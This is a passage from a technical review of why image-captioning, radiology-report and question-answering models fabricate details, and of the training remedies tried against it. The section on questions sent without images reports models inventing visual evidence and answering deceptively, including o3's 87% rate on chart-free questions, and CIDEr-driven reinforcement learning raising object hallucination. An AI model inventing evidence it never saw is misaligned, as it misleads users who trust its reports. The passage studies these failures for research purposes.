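The setting that removed the most comparisons, γ = 0.5, also had the most major errors. The share of reports with a major error rose from 64% (21 of 33) to 85% (28 of 33). A difference of seven reports is weak evidence, but RadGraph F1 also fell, from 0.20 to 0.17, so the loss of accuracy is probably real. Ordinary DPO removed more than two thirds of the flagged lines without increasing major errors, so it is the safer choice on this evidence.

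Nearly two thirds of the original model's reports contained a major error, so invented comparisons were far from its only problem.

### Supplying the earlier scans

Editing and DPO discourage comparisons, but a doctor may want to know whether a patient is getting better. The alternative is to give the model the scans the radiologist had. The full MAIRA-2 model receives the current front and side views, the previous front view and the previous report. It also receives three short sections of the current report. "Indication" gives the reason for the scan, "Technique" describes how the hospital took it, and "Comparison" records whether the radiologist consulted earlier scans.

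Bannur and colleagues measured what happened when they withheld the earlier study (the scan and its report), the Comparison section or both. In all 2,181 test cases, the patient had an earlier study. The last column is an F-score for identifying 14 types of finding, averaged over the types:

| Withheld in training | Withheld in testing | Reports mentioning a comparison | ROUGE-L | Findings F-score |
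|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 85.6% | 38.4 | 43.7 |
| Nothing | Comparison section | 71.2% | 29.8 | 39.9 |
| Nothing | Earlier study | 72.9% | 37.9 | 39.2 |
| Nothing | Both | 38.6% | 27.3 | 35.8 |
| Both | Both | 75.8% | 33.9 | 39.3 |

When neither input was available in testing, the model trained with them mentioned comparisons about half as often as the model trained without them. Its training data included patients with and without an earlier study, so it could learn that comparisons belong only in some reports. Even so, 38.6% of its reports mentioned a comparison, when the rate should have been close to zero.

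When the model had the Comparison section but no earlier study, it mentioned comparisons in 72.9% of its reports. ROUGE-L hardly fell, although the model identified the findings less accurately. Bannur and colleagues suggest that the section cues the model on whether to write about change, but that the model needs the earlier image to get the change right. Other text in a prompt can give the same cue. *CCD* (2025) shows a MIMIC-CXR case in which the clinical notes refer to a side view and earlier X-rays, but the model has only one frontal image.

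#### What the 12.2% and 18.0% measure

*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset of this kind, C-SRRG, built from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. It includes multiple views, the indication, the technique and a variable number of earlier studies, though the paper's models used at most the two most recent.

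To measure invented comparisons, they trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads images and text, once without this context and once with it. They then tested both versions without any context. A report counted as containing a "temporal hallucination" if it included at least one of 33 words or phrases, such as "new", "stable" or "worsening":

| Section of the report | Trained without context | Trained with context | Difference |
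|---|---|---|---|
| Findings (detailed observations) | 611 of 2,668 (22.9%) | 285 of 2,668 (10.7%) | 12.2 points |
| Impression (short conclusion) | 1,734 of 3,955 (43.8%) | 1,021 of 3,955 (25.8%) | 18.0 points |

The paper summarises these results as reductions of 12.2% and 18.0%, but these are percentage points. The number of flagged reports fell by 53% for findings and 41% for impressions. These results don't measure how well the model describes change when it has the earlier scans, because it had none in this test. The count also depends on single words, so a report that mentioned "recent surgery" would be flagged.

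A language model can identify comparisons more accurately than a word list. Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, using 1,975 sentences from 500 reports that people had labelled. Language models detected comparisons with an F-score of 94.0%, while an existing tool scored 82.7%.

Training with context had little effect on accuracy when the context was missing in testing. On the main test set, Kang and colleagues report an F-score for clinical content on findings of 40.6 for the model trained with context and 40.2 for the model trained without it. On impressions, the scores were 51.6 and 52.7. When the model trained with context also had it in testing, its scores rose to 43.4 on findings and 57.1 on impressions.

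Little of this improvement came from the earlier scans. Kang and colleagues added the types of context one after another. The last step added the earlier studies and the Comparison section, and it raised the findings score by only 0.3 points and the impression score by 1.2. A developer who looked only at these scores might decide the earlier scans were not worth the extra computation.

Two recent scans may also be the wrong ones to supply. *TALON* (2026) points out that a recent scan can reveal a sudden change, while an older one can show that a condition is long-standing. Its system compares the current image with each earlier one separately and can handle any number of earlier images, including none. A patient on a first visit has no earlier scans, so a model still has to learn when to leave comparisons out.

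### Steering the model's activations

Li and colleagues object that a model retrained on edited reports permanently loses the ability to describe real changes. They instead steer the model by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it writes, and leave its parameters unchanged. A user could turn the steering off when an earlier scan is available.

They first need to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to making comparisons. They take pairs of reports on the same image, one from MIMIC-CXR and one with the comparisons removed, run both through the model and subtract one set of activations from the other. The differences also reflect medical content, because some findings are more likely than others to come with words such as "stable". Li and colleagues therefore have a language model sort the findings into categories such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged".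 They extract the main direction of difference for each category, make these directions perpendicular to one another and average them to obtain a vector v. While the model writes, they replace an activation h with

h′ = ‖h‖ · unit(h/‖h‖ + λv),

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and "unit" rescales a vector to length 1. A negative λ moves the activation away from comparisons without changing its length.

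The medical content is meant to average out because it differs between categories, leaving the habit of comparing, which is common to all of them. But making the directions perpendicular removes from each later direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones, including part of that habit, so the case for the method depends on its results.

Those results are mixed. Li and colleagues tested only the impression section, mainly with a model called BiomedGPT. Steering reduced the average number of sentences with comparison words as follows:

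| Dataset | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.22 per report | 0.16 |
| IU-Xray | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the F-score for identifying findings rose from 0.22 to 0.32, so suppressing comparisons did not reduce accuracy there. On CheXpert Plus, a classifier's score for invented comparisons fell from 0.22 to 0.15, but the share of words in comparison phrases rose from 15.8% to 17.2%. Li and colleagues report results at the best steering strength for each dataset, which probably look better than results at a strength chosen in advance.

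Steering can change more than the comparisons. In one published example, the original model's report located a catheter's tip in the superior vena cava, a large vein near the heart, and described worsening fluid in the lungs. The steered model's report located the tip in a different vein and left out the fluid, which the radiologist had reported.

Steering had no effect on another model, LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues attribute this to how that model combines images with text, but its reports contained almost no comparison phrases even without steering, so there was almost nothing to suppress.

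### When the test set rewards inventions

Even a remedy that works can look like a failure if the test references still contain comparisons. Suppose a patient's heart size is normal in both the old and new scans, and the radiologist writes "Heart size is unchanged". A model that sees only the new scan and writes "Heart size is normal" matches three words out of four, for an F-score of 0.75. A model that writes "Heart size is unchanged" without seeing the old scan scores 1. If an editor changes the reference to "Heart size is normal", the two scores swap.

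Bannur and colleagues' results show the same problem on real reports. In their test, 91.8% of the radiologists' reports mentioned a comparison. When neither model had the earlier study or the Comparison section, one mentioned comparisons in 75.8% of its reports and the other in 38.6%. The first scored higher on every measure in the table above. It also scored higher, 50.6% to 45.5%, on RadFact precision, the share of a model's sentences that a language model judges to follow from the reference. Bannur and colleagues designed that measure to penalise hallucinations, but an invented "unchanged" counts as correct if the radiologist wrote the same thing.

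The invented comparisons may not explain the whole gap. The lower-scoring model had learned to rely on inputs it was not given in the test, and it was also worse at identifying findings.

Banerjee and colleagues scored their models against the original and edited reports for the same 1,383 cases. On the original reports, the model before DPO had a RadGraph F1 of 0.201, compared with 0.194 for ordinary DPO. On the edited reports, ordinary DPO was ahead, with 0.193 to 0.192. Both differences are within the margin of error. On RadCliQ, a measure designed to reflect radiologists' opinions, ordinary DPO did better on both sets, but its advantage was statistically significant only on the edited one.

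Even after editing, the test reports contained about 1.24 flagged lines each, down from 3.43, so a model could still get some credit for invented comparisons. The plain fine-tuned model had the best RadGraph and RadCliQ scores on both versions of the test set, so a developer who chose by either score would have released a model that wrote almost as many comparisons as the original.

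## Image captions with details the model cannot see

A hospital can usually find the earlier X-ray that a report mentions, but a fact in an ordinary caption, such as the town in the wedding example, may not be in any image. Other facts are in the picture, like the small lettering on the noticeboard, but the model's vision encoder does not capture them. Where the image lacks the fact, developers have taken names out of the captions or supplied a text that contains them. They have also cut details that are in the image but that a particular model cannot make out.

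### Names, places and dates

Many web pages include short descriptions of their images, called alt-text, for people who cannot see them. *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018) turned such descriptions into a training dataset of about 3.3 million captioned images. In a blog post about the dataset, Sharma and Soricut (2018) explain that a large majority of the otherwise suitable captions contained proper names, which a captioning model can hardly infer from pixels. Their software replaced each name with a general term or deleted it. "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" became "actor on the red carpet", and "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" became "Crowd at a concert". They then kept only general terms that occurred more than 100 times. Together, the filters discarded 99.94% of some 5 billion candidate images.

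The edited captions are close to input-conditioned references, but the software derived the general term from the name rather than the picture. A photograph of a woman on a red carpet may not show that she is an actor, so "actor" can still be a fact unavailable to the model.

Human raters preferred captions from models trained on this dataset to those from models trained on MS-COCO, an older collection. That comparison doesn't show whether removing names helped, because MS-COCO's captions don't contain names either. The drawback of removing them is clearer. Someone who relies on alt-text may want to know who is on the red carpet, and a model trained this way has learned to leave names out. Sharma and Soricut suggest handling names as a separate task that could use location data or software that reads text in images.

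Names, places, dates and similar details are harder to delete from the captions of news photographs. In *GoodNews*, a dataset of 466,000 New York Times images, about 95% of the captions contain at least one such detail, and these details make up a fifth of the words. Biten, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Good News, Everyone!*, therefore gave the model the article as well as the picture. Their system first writes a template such as "PERSON taught in ORGANIZATION in DATE". It then fills each placeholder with an item of the right type from the article, using the model's attention to the article's sentences to guide the choice.

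The captions were scored with CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with its reference and gives rare ones more weight. An ordinary captioner that saw only the picture scored 1.67. The same design scored 10.03 when it wrote templates and the system filled them with random items of the right type from the article. The best version, which chose the items by attention, scored 12.79. Most of the improvement therefore came from having items of the right type in the right places, and comparatively little from choosing the right ones. Even in the version that chose most accurately, only 9% of the inserted items matched the reference exactly and 21% matched in part.

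The article gave the model many of the names, but the model still had to work out which ones belonged to the picture. One reference caption describes a couple in their cabin, but the model placed them "in their home in Echo Park", presumably a location from elsewhere in the article. *Transform and Tell* (Tran, Mathews and Xie, 2020) addressed this by linking words in the caption to faces and objects in the image. Together with a stronger language model and other changes, this raised the CIDEr score on GoodNews from 13 to 54.

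### Invented objects

MS-COCO's captions describe what is visible, so a model trained on them should have less reason to guess. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that such models still invented objects. They introduced a measure called CHAIR, which has two versions:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with an invented object / all captions

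An object counts as invented if neither the image's object labels nor any of its reference captions include it. Using both matters because people leave objects out of captions, and the labels include "dining table" but not a coffee table. The measure covers only 80 types of object and ignores names, colours and numbers.

In one example, a model wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench". The picture has no bench, so one of the caption's three objects is invented and its CHAIR_i is 0.33. Another model wrote only that she was talking on a cell phone. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, and the correct one scored 0.54. No reference caption mentions a bench, so the extra credit presumably came from nearby words such as "sitting on a", much as "in Leeds" earns credit for "in" when the town is wrong.

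Across individual captions, CIDEr correlated at only 0.19 to 0.26 with the absence of invented objects, depending on the model. The correlation was slightly higher for SPICE, another standard caption score, at 0.22 to 0.32.

Rohrbach and colleagues also compared models before and after a round of reinforcement learning that used CIDEr as the reward:

| Model | CIDEr | Captions with an invented object |
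|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |

CIDEr rose in every case, and the rate of invented objects rose in the three models where it had been lowest. The proposed explanation is that CIDEr does not penalise invented objects enough. The method of generating text also affects the rate. After this training, Att2In's rate was 12.2% with beam search and 10.8% without it.

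Training a model to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones had the opposite effect. The model's rate of invention fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, while its CIDEr score dropped from 100.4 to 79.3.

The invented objects follow common patterns in language. Dining tables were the most common, often after "sitting" or "on top of". The models that invented the most objects made errors that a language model would also make without seeing the image. One invented object could lead to another, as when a model wrongly mentioned a "cat" and then added a "chair". This resembles the error Ortega and colleagues describe, of treating one's own guess as evidence.

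### Details the encoder does not register

MS-COCO's captions average 11 words. Newer datasets have captions ten times as long, and small models trained on them have to reproduce details they may be unable to see. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues suspected that this mismatch causes fabrication and built a method called KnowAda to remove it (*Bridging the Visual Gap*, 2024).

They worked with DOCCI, a set of images whose human-written captions average 122 words. One caption describes a monorail in Las Vegas, with three limousines parked below it and the Sahara hotel behind. The method has three steps:

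1. A language model turns the caption into questions, such as what kind of vehicle is visible and how many limousines are parked.
2. The captioning model looks at the image and answers each question several times. Another language model checks the answers against the caption. The difficulty of a question is the share of wrong answers, so a question with six wrong answers out of ten has a difficulty of 0.6.
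3. If the difficulty exceeds a threshold T, the detail counts as unknown, and Google's Gemini model deletes it from the caption or makes it vaguer.

In the main experiments T was 20%, so a detail stayed only if the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The rewritten caption has "vehicles" instead of "three limousines" and "a hotel" instead of "the Sahara hotel". On average, each model did not know five or six details per caption, and rewriting shortened the captions to between 81 and 84 words. The three models shared only about half of their unknown details, so each model needs its own version of the dataset.

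Yanuka and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the original and on the rewritten captions, using both the human-written set and one that Gemini had written. To score the results, they split every generated caption into single claims and had Gemini compare each with the original human description. The table shows what changed when the rewritten captions replaced the originals in training:

| Model and source of captions | Claims the description contradicts | Details in the description that the model covers | Words per caption |
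|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, human | 47.2% → 33.7% | 33.7% → 25.8% | 109 → 55 |
| LLaVA-7B, Gemini | 39.1% → 31.0% | 39.7% → 34.5% | 79 → 54 |
| TinyLLaVA, human | 53.0% → 42.6% | 22.4% → 19.1% | 100 → 53 |
| TinyLLaVA, Gemini | 38.1% → 22.9% | 26.3% → 25.4% | 71 → 51 |
| PaliGemma, human | 41.6% → 38.3% | 24.6% → 28.7% | 62 → 65 |
| PaliGemma, Gemini | 38.9% → 32.4% | 39.2% → 36.4% | 72 → 54 |

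False claims became less common for every model, and coverage fell in five cases out of six. People who checked a small sample of captions against the images found the same tradeoff. For LLaVA-7B with human-written captions, the share of claims they judged false fell from 33.4% to 17.1%, and coverage fell from 48.1% to 31.8%. A higher threshold keeps more detail but also more errors.

A control experiment makes it doubtful that the unknown details were the main cause. Yanuka and colleagues repeated the KnowAda procedure for LLaVA-7B but removed information at random instead of the details the model had failed on. The share of contradicted claims was 34.7%, compared with 33.7% for the targeted version and 47.2% for the original captions. Coverage was 23.9%, compared with 25.8% for the targeted version. They conclude that the unknown details matter, and the targeted version did better on every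 measure, but random deletion achieved more than nine tenths of KnowAda's reduction in contradicted claims. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on captions that contain less information. The method of removing information still makes some difference, because cutting whole sentences, or asking Gemini to simplify the caption without specifying which details the model had failed on, gave a worse balance of errors and detail than KnowAda.

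The test of a model's knowledge also doesn't check whether the model uses the image. It keeps a detail if the model can answer a question about it four times out of five, even if the model answers from habit. Asking the same questions without the image would have shown which answers depended on it.

### Questions about images that nobody supplied

Several groups have since run that check on question answering. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models with no image attached. They counted a "mirage" whenever a model described visual details without expressing doubt or saying that the image was missing. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included extra instructions like those benchmarks often use, the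 rate for most models was between 90% and 100%. The invented details included licence plate numbers, expiry dates and, for medical questions, serious diseases.

The behaviour is common in other tests too, though rates vary with the model and the questions. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models, using blank and unrelated images as well as relevant ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that asked about scientific charts after removing every chart. OpenAI's o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time. GPT-5's reasoning version, whose training had included requests with missing inputs, did so 9% of the time. The later *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was at first more likely than earlier models to make up answers in this situation. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts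 with strict formats such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention that the chart is missing.

#### Benchmarks that reward a blind answer

Models often score well on visual benchmarks without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos, and on average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them. *MMGist* (2026) gave five smaller commercial and open models only the text of each question. They answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, which covers science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university-level subjects. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, removing the visual evidence lowered average accuracy by 21 points to 51.5%, still twice the rate expected by chance.

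Some of these answers rest on general knowledge and are fabrications only if the model presents them as something it saw. Others rely on patterns in how the questions were written. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) measures these patterns by training a model on only the text of some of a benchmark's questions, then testing it on only the text of the rest. This training raised a small model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates. It helped little on MMMU, although GPT-4o could already answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without the image.

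A model can even score lower when it treats the image as missing. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. In 23 of the 30 subjects, it was less accurate when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. They suggest that a model which behaves as if it has the image uses cues in the question that it does not use when openly guessing.

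Their remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models can answer correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. That figure exaggerates the problem, because luck alone would remove many questions. If three models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of questions (1 − 0.75³). The filter also distorts the scores. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after cleaning, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Presumably, the wording of the remaining questions points to a wrong answer.

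Designers can also write questions that need the image from the start. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 34 and 61 points lower on the benchmark's basic questions without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on its 522 tasks with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. The model still invented evidence when it could not see the scene. Asked whether a musician could reach out and touch the director, it replied that the director was "too far away", which was right but had no basis in anything the model had been shown.

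#### Does training cause it?

These tests show that models answer without the image, but they don't show why. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models learn the easiest way to produce the expected answer, which often doesn't involve the image, and they call for controlled training experiments.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, supply both an argument and such an experiment. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Under likelihood training, the lowest average loss for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once both are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q). The difference,

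H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose the question is what colour a bus is, 90% of the buses are red and the rest blue, and the picture always settles the matter. A model that looks can reach a loss of 0, and one that always gives red a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.33. If the colours were evenly split, the blind model's loss would be 0.69. The more predictable the answers, the less training favours looking.

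The training data also contain no questions with missing images, so the loss doesn't directly constrain what the model does with one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model averages over the images that usually accompany such a question, but this is an assumption. The averaging would follow Gao's formula, with the image as the hidden fact.

For the experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B several times with the same settings and different examples. Some versions learned only from valid pairs of images and questions. Others also saw the same questions with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (one chest X-ray for another, say) or a wrong image of a different kind, and learned to decline. The first three columns of figures show how often each version answered as if it had the right image:

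| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, other kind | Valid questions declined | Accuracy on valid questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Valid only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% | 56.2% |
| Valid and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Valid, plus unanswerable questions about valid images | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
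| Valid, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers to answerable questions raised the overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Only the examples differed between the fine-tuned versions, so this is good evidence that training can cause the behaviour, at least in this model. A language model flagged the mirages, and human annotators confirmed only about 60% of those in a sample, but judging errors are unlikely to explain so large a change.

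It is less certain how fine-tuning raised the rate. When Ahmed and colleagues instructed the original model to answer directly, without fine-tuning it, its rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. Fine-tuning may therefore have worked mainly by teaching the model to give a bare answer, with no room for a remark about the image, as the strict formats did with GPT-5.2. The experiment also doesn't explain how the original model acquired its 44.7% rate.

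Training the model to decline questions when one kind of evidence was missing only partly taught it to decline when other kinds were missing. After training with black images, it still answered more than 90% of questions paired with a wrong image. A version trained with wrong images of the same kind as the correct one answered only 5.0% of questions paired with an image of another kind, but 62.4% of those paired with a black image. The version trained on every kind of missing evidence declined 22.2% of valid questions, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

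The full method adds an earlier stage that trains the model to match questions with images. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the method reduced mirage rates from 45–88% to 3–18%. The lowest rate came from a version of InternVL3-8B that also declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

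## Question answering: training on answers the model does not know

A factual question such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" comes with no picture, table or article, so a model without a search tool can answer only from what it learned earlier. One model may have learned the reference answer, "Ernest Holmes", when another has not.

Developers usually teach a pretrained model to answer questions by fine-tuning it on a much smaller set of questions and answers. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 that this step can teach a model to make things up (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*).

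The Decoder reports his example of a training question that asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". This example teaches the model to report what it knows if it read about the film in pretraining, but to answer without knowing if it didn't. The right answer to train on therefore depends on what the model knows, which the people who write the answers usually can't tell.

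Goldberg (2023) makes the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorise the question and answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Developers want the model to generalise, however, and from such examples it would learn to invent answers. A reader commented under the post that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper was evidence against this, since its fine-tuned models hallucinated less than the base models. That comparison doesn't separate training answers the models knew from those they didn't, so it doesn't settle whether Goldberg is right.

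### Sorting questions by what a model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, made that separation for PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They put each question to the pretrained model with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random, 170 in all, and sorted the questions into four categories:

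| Category | Most probable answer | Randomly drawn answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with every set of examples | Any | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some sets | Any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known answers but few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the Unknown questions made little difference to accuracy.

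The damage came with longer training. After 50 passes the model had learned every answer in the training set, and the larger the share of Unknown questions, the further its accuracy on new ones had fallen. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to all their runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share learned) − 8.3 × (Unknown share learned),

where both shares are fractions of the whole training set. Fully learning the Unknown half of an evenly mixed set should therefore cost about 4 points. With such a set, accuracy did fall from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

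Training on one category at a time shows which answers the model lost. Each cell gives accuracy on test questions at the best stopping point and after 50 passes:

| Trained only on | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions | All test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% | 40.5% → 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% | 43.6% → 43.2% |
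| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% | 39.2% → 35.4% |
| Unknown | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% | 37.5% → 25.8% |

The model trained on Unknown questions got nearly half of the HighlyKnown ones wrong, though the pretrained model had reliably answered them. Training worked best on questions the model only sometimes got right, perhaps because they gave it practice at retrieving facts it half knew.

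Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven kinds of question that were absent from training, such as who founded something, after training on questions such as where a place is. Learning Unknown answers lowered accuracy on these new questions too, though by less (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). The researchers take this drop as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

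### Why known answers disappear

A habit of guessing doesn't obviously explain why a model would forget an answer it knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with two Qwen models and one Llama model and found the same pattern. The smallest model's accuracy on known questions kept out of training reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown answers. When the training set contained no unknown answers, accuracy stayed near 96%.

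They then tested whether the loss came from the habit of answering or from new facts overwriting similar old ones. They taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the habit of answering caused the loss, both kinds should do equal damage, because the model has no knowledge of either. A million identifiers lowered its score on real places by at most 4 points, while a million city-like names lowered it by 39.

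Two intermediate kinds of name, made by replacing parts of the spliced ones with random characters, fell in between. The similarity in this table is the average cosine similarity between the pretrained model's internal representations of the invented names and of real cities:

| 10,000 invented places named with | Similarity to real cities | Drop on known questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
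| Spliced names, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Spliced names, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Spliced names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each place x has a vector k_x, and the model finds the country by comparing that vector with everything it has stored. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, by an amount proportional to the overlap ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩. If enough of these increases add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

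This is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting. It doesn't refute Schulman, because his claim was about questions the model can't answer, and Kaplan and colleagues measured only questions it could answer before. The model also wasn't given the option of saying "I don't know" in these experiments.

Other methods reduce interference specifically. Kaplan and colleagues froze a copy of the model after one pass over known questions, then trained the model on the full set with a penalty for drifting from the copy's probabilities. They call this self-distillation, but the frozen copy that acts as the teacher has no extra information, unlike the teachers that had seen the solution. With this method, accuracy on known questions fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Updating only the attention layers, which move information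 between words, kept accuracy on known questions at 93%, but the model could answer only 1% of the unknown ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning did less damage on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level.

### What the model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the questions that Schulman had in mind. A model can't easily learn a separate answer for each unfamiliar training question, but it can lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. The best it can do without using the question at all is a "blind guess",

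P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the target for each, and L is the training loss. Under likelihood training, P_unf is simply the mix of answers in those examples. It is Gao's average again, with the answer itself as the hidden fact. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

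One test of this idea used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, half were B and half were C, while the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set spread its probability over all four letters, while the model trained on the second moved towards half B and half C. Only the unfamiliar examples differed between the two sets, so they must have determined how the models answered unfamiliar questions.

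If unfamiliar examples set the model's default response, a developer can choose a better default. On TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions, Kang and colleagues changed the target for unfamiliar questions to "I don't know". The resulting model declined more often as questions became less familiar, whereas a model trained on the correct answers gave more wrong answers. In a control, they put the same number of "I don't know" targets on randomly chosen questions. That model declined equally often whether or not the question was familiar. So the "I don't know" targets have to be on questions unfamiliar to the model, which is Schulman's point that the right target depends on what the model knows.

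Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their evenly mixed training set. They report accuracy only on the questions each model answered, 61.8% with relabelling and 43.0% without, but the relabelled model answered only 58.7% of them. As shares of all test questions, the results at the best stopping point are:

| Target for Unknown training questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
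| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers and about a sixth of the right ones. A developer who counted only right answers would reject it, but the relabelled model would score higher if grading deducted more than about a fifth of a point for each wrong answer. Relabelling also stopped accuracy from declining with longer training. After 50 passes, the model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered.

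Rewards can also set a model's default response to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions, because a random choice among four letters averages −1.75. When abstaining scored 0, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 0.6, and the models increasingly abstained.

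### Long answers

Giving a model documents to consult should make more facts available to it, but this helps only if training teaches the model to use them. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found that their own system had not learned to use the documents it was given. They trained it on ELI5, a set of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For each question, the system retrieved seven Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer. It had the best combined score on the public leaderboard.

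Replacing the retrieved passages with random ones lowered the average ROUGE-L score only from 24.4 to 24.2. Human readers preferred answers written with the retrieved passages in 40% of comparisons and those written with random passages in 33%. At another setting of the text generator, readers preferred the answers written with random passages, by 37% to 31%.

A likely reason is that the Reddit users wrote from their own knowledge and never saw those passages. Excluding words from the question, only 28.8% of the nouns, names and numbers in their answers appeared in the retrieved passages, compared with 15.1% in random ones. Because the passages have so little connection to the reference answers, a model can do nearly as well in training if it ignores the passages. Krishna and colleagues suspect this is one cause and point to another. At least 81% of the test questions in their sample had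 a paraphrase in the training set, so the system could often reuse what it had learned there.

ROUGE-L gave no warning, because it rewards text that resembles an answer:

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier retrieval system | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
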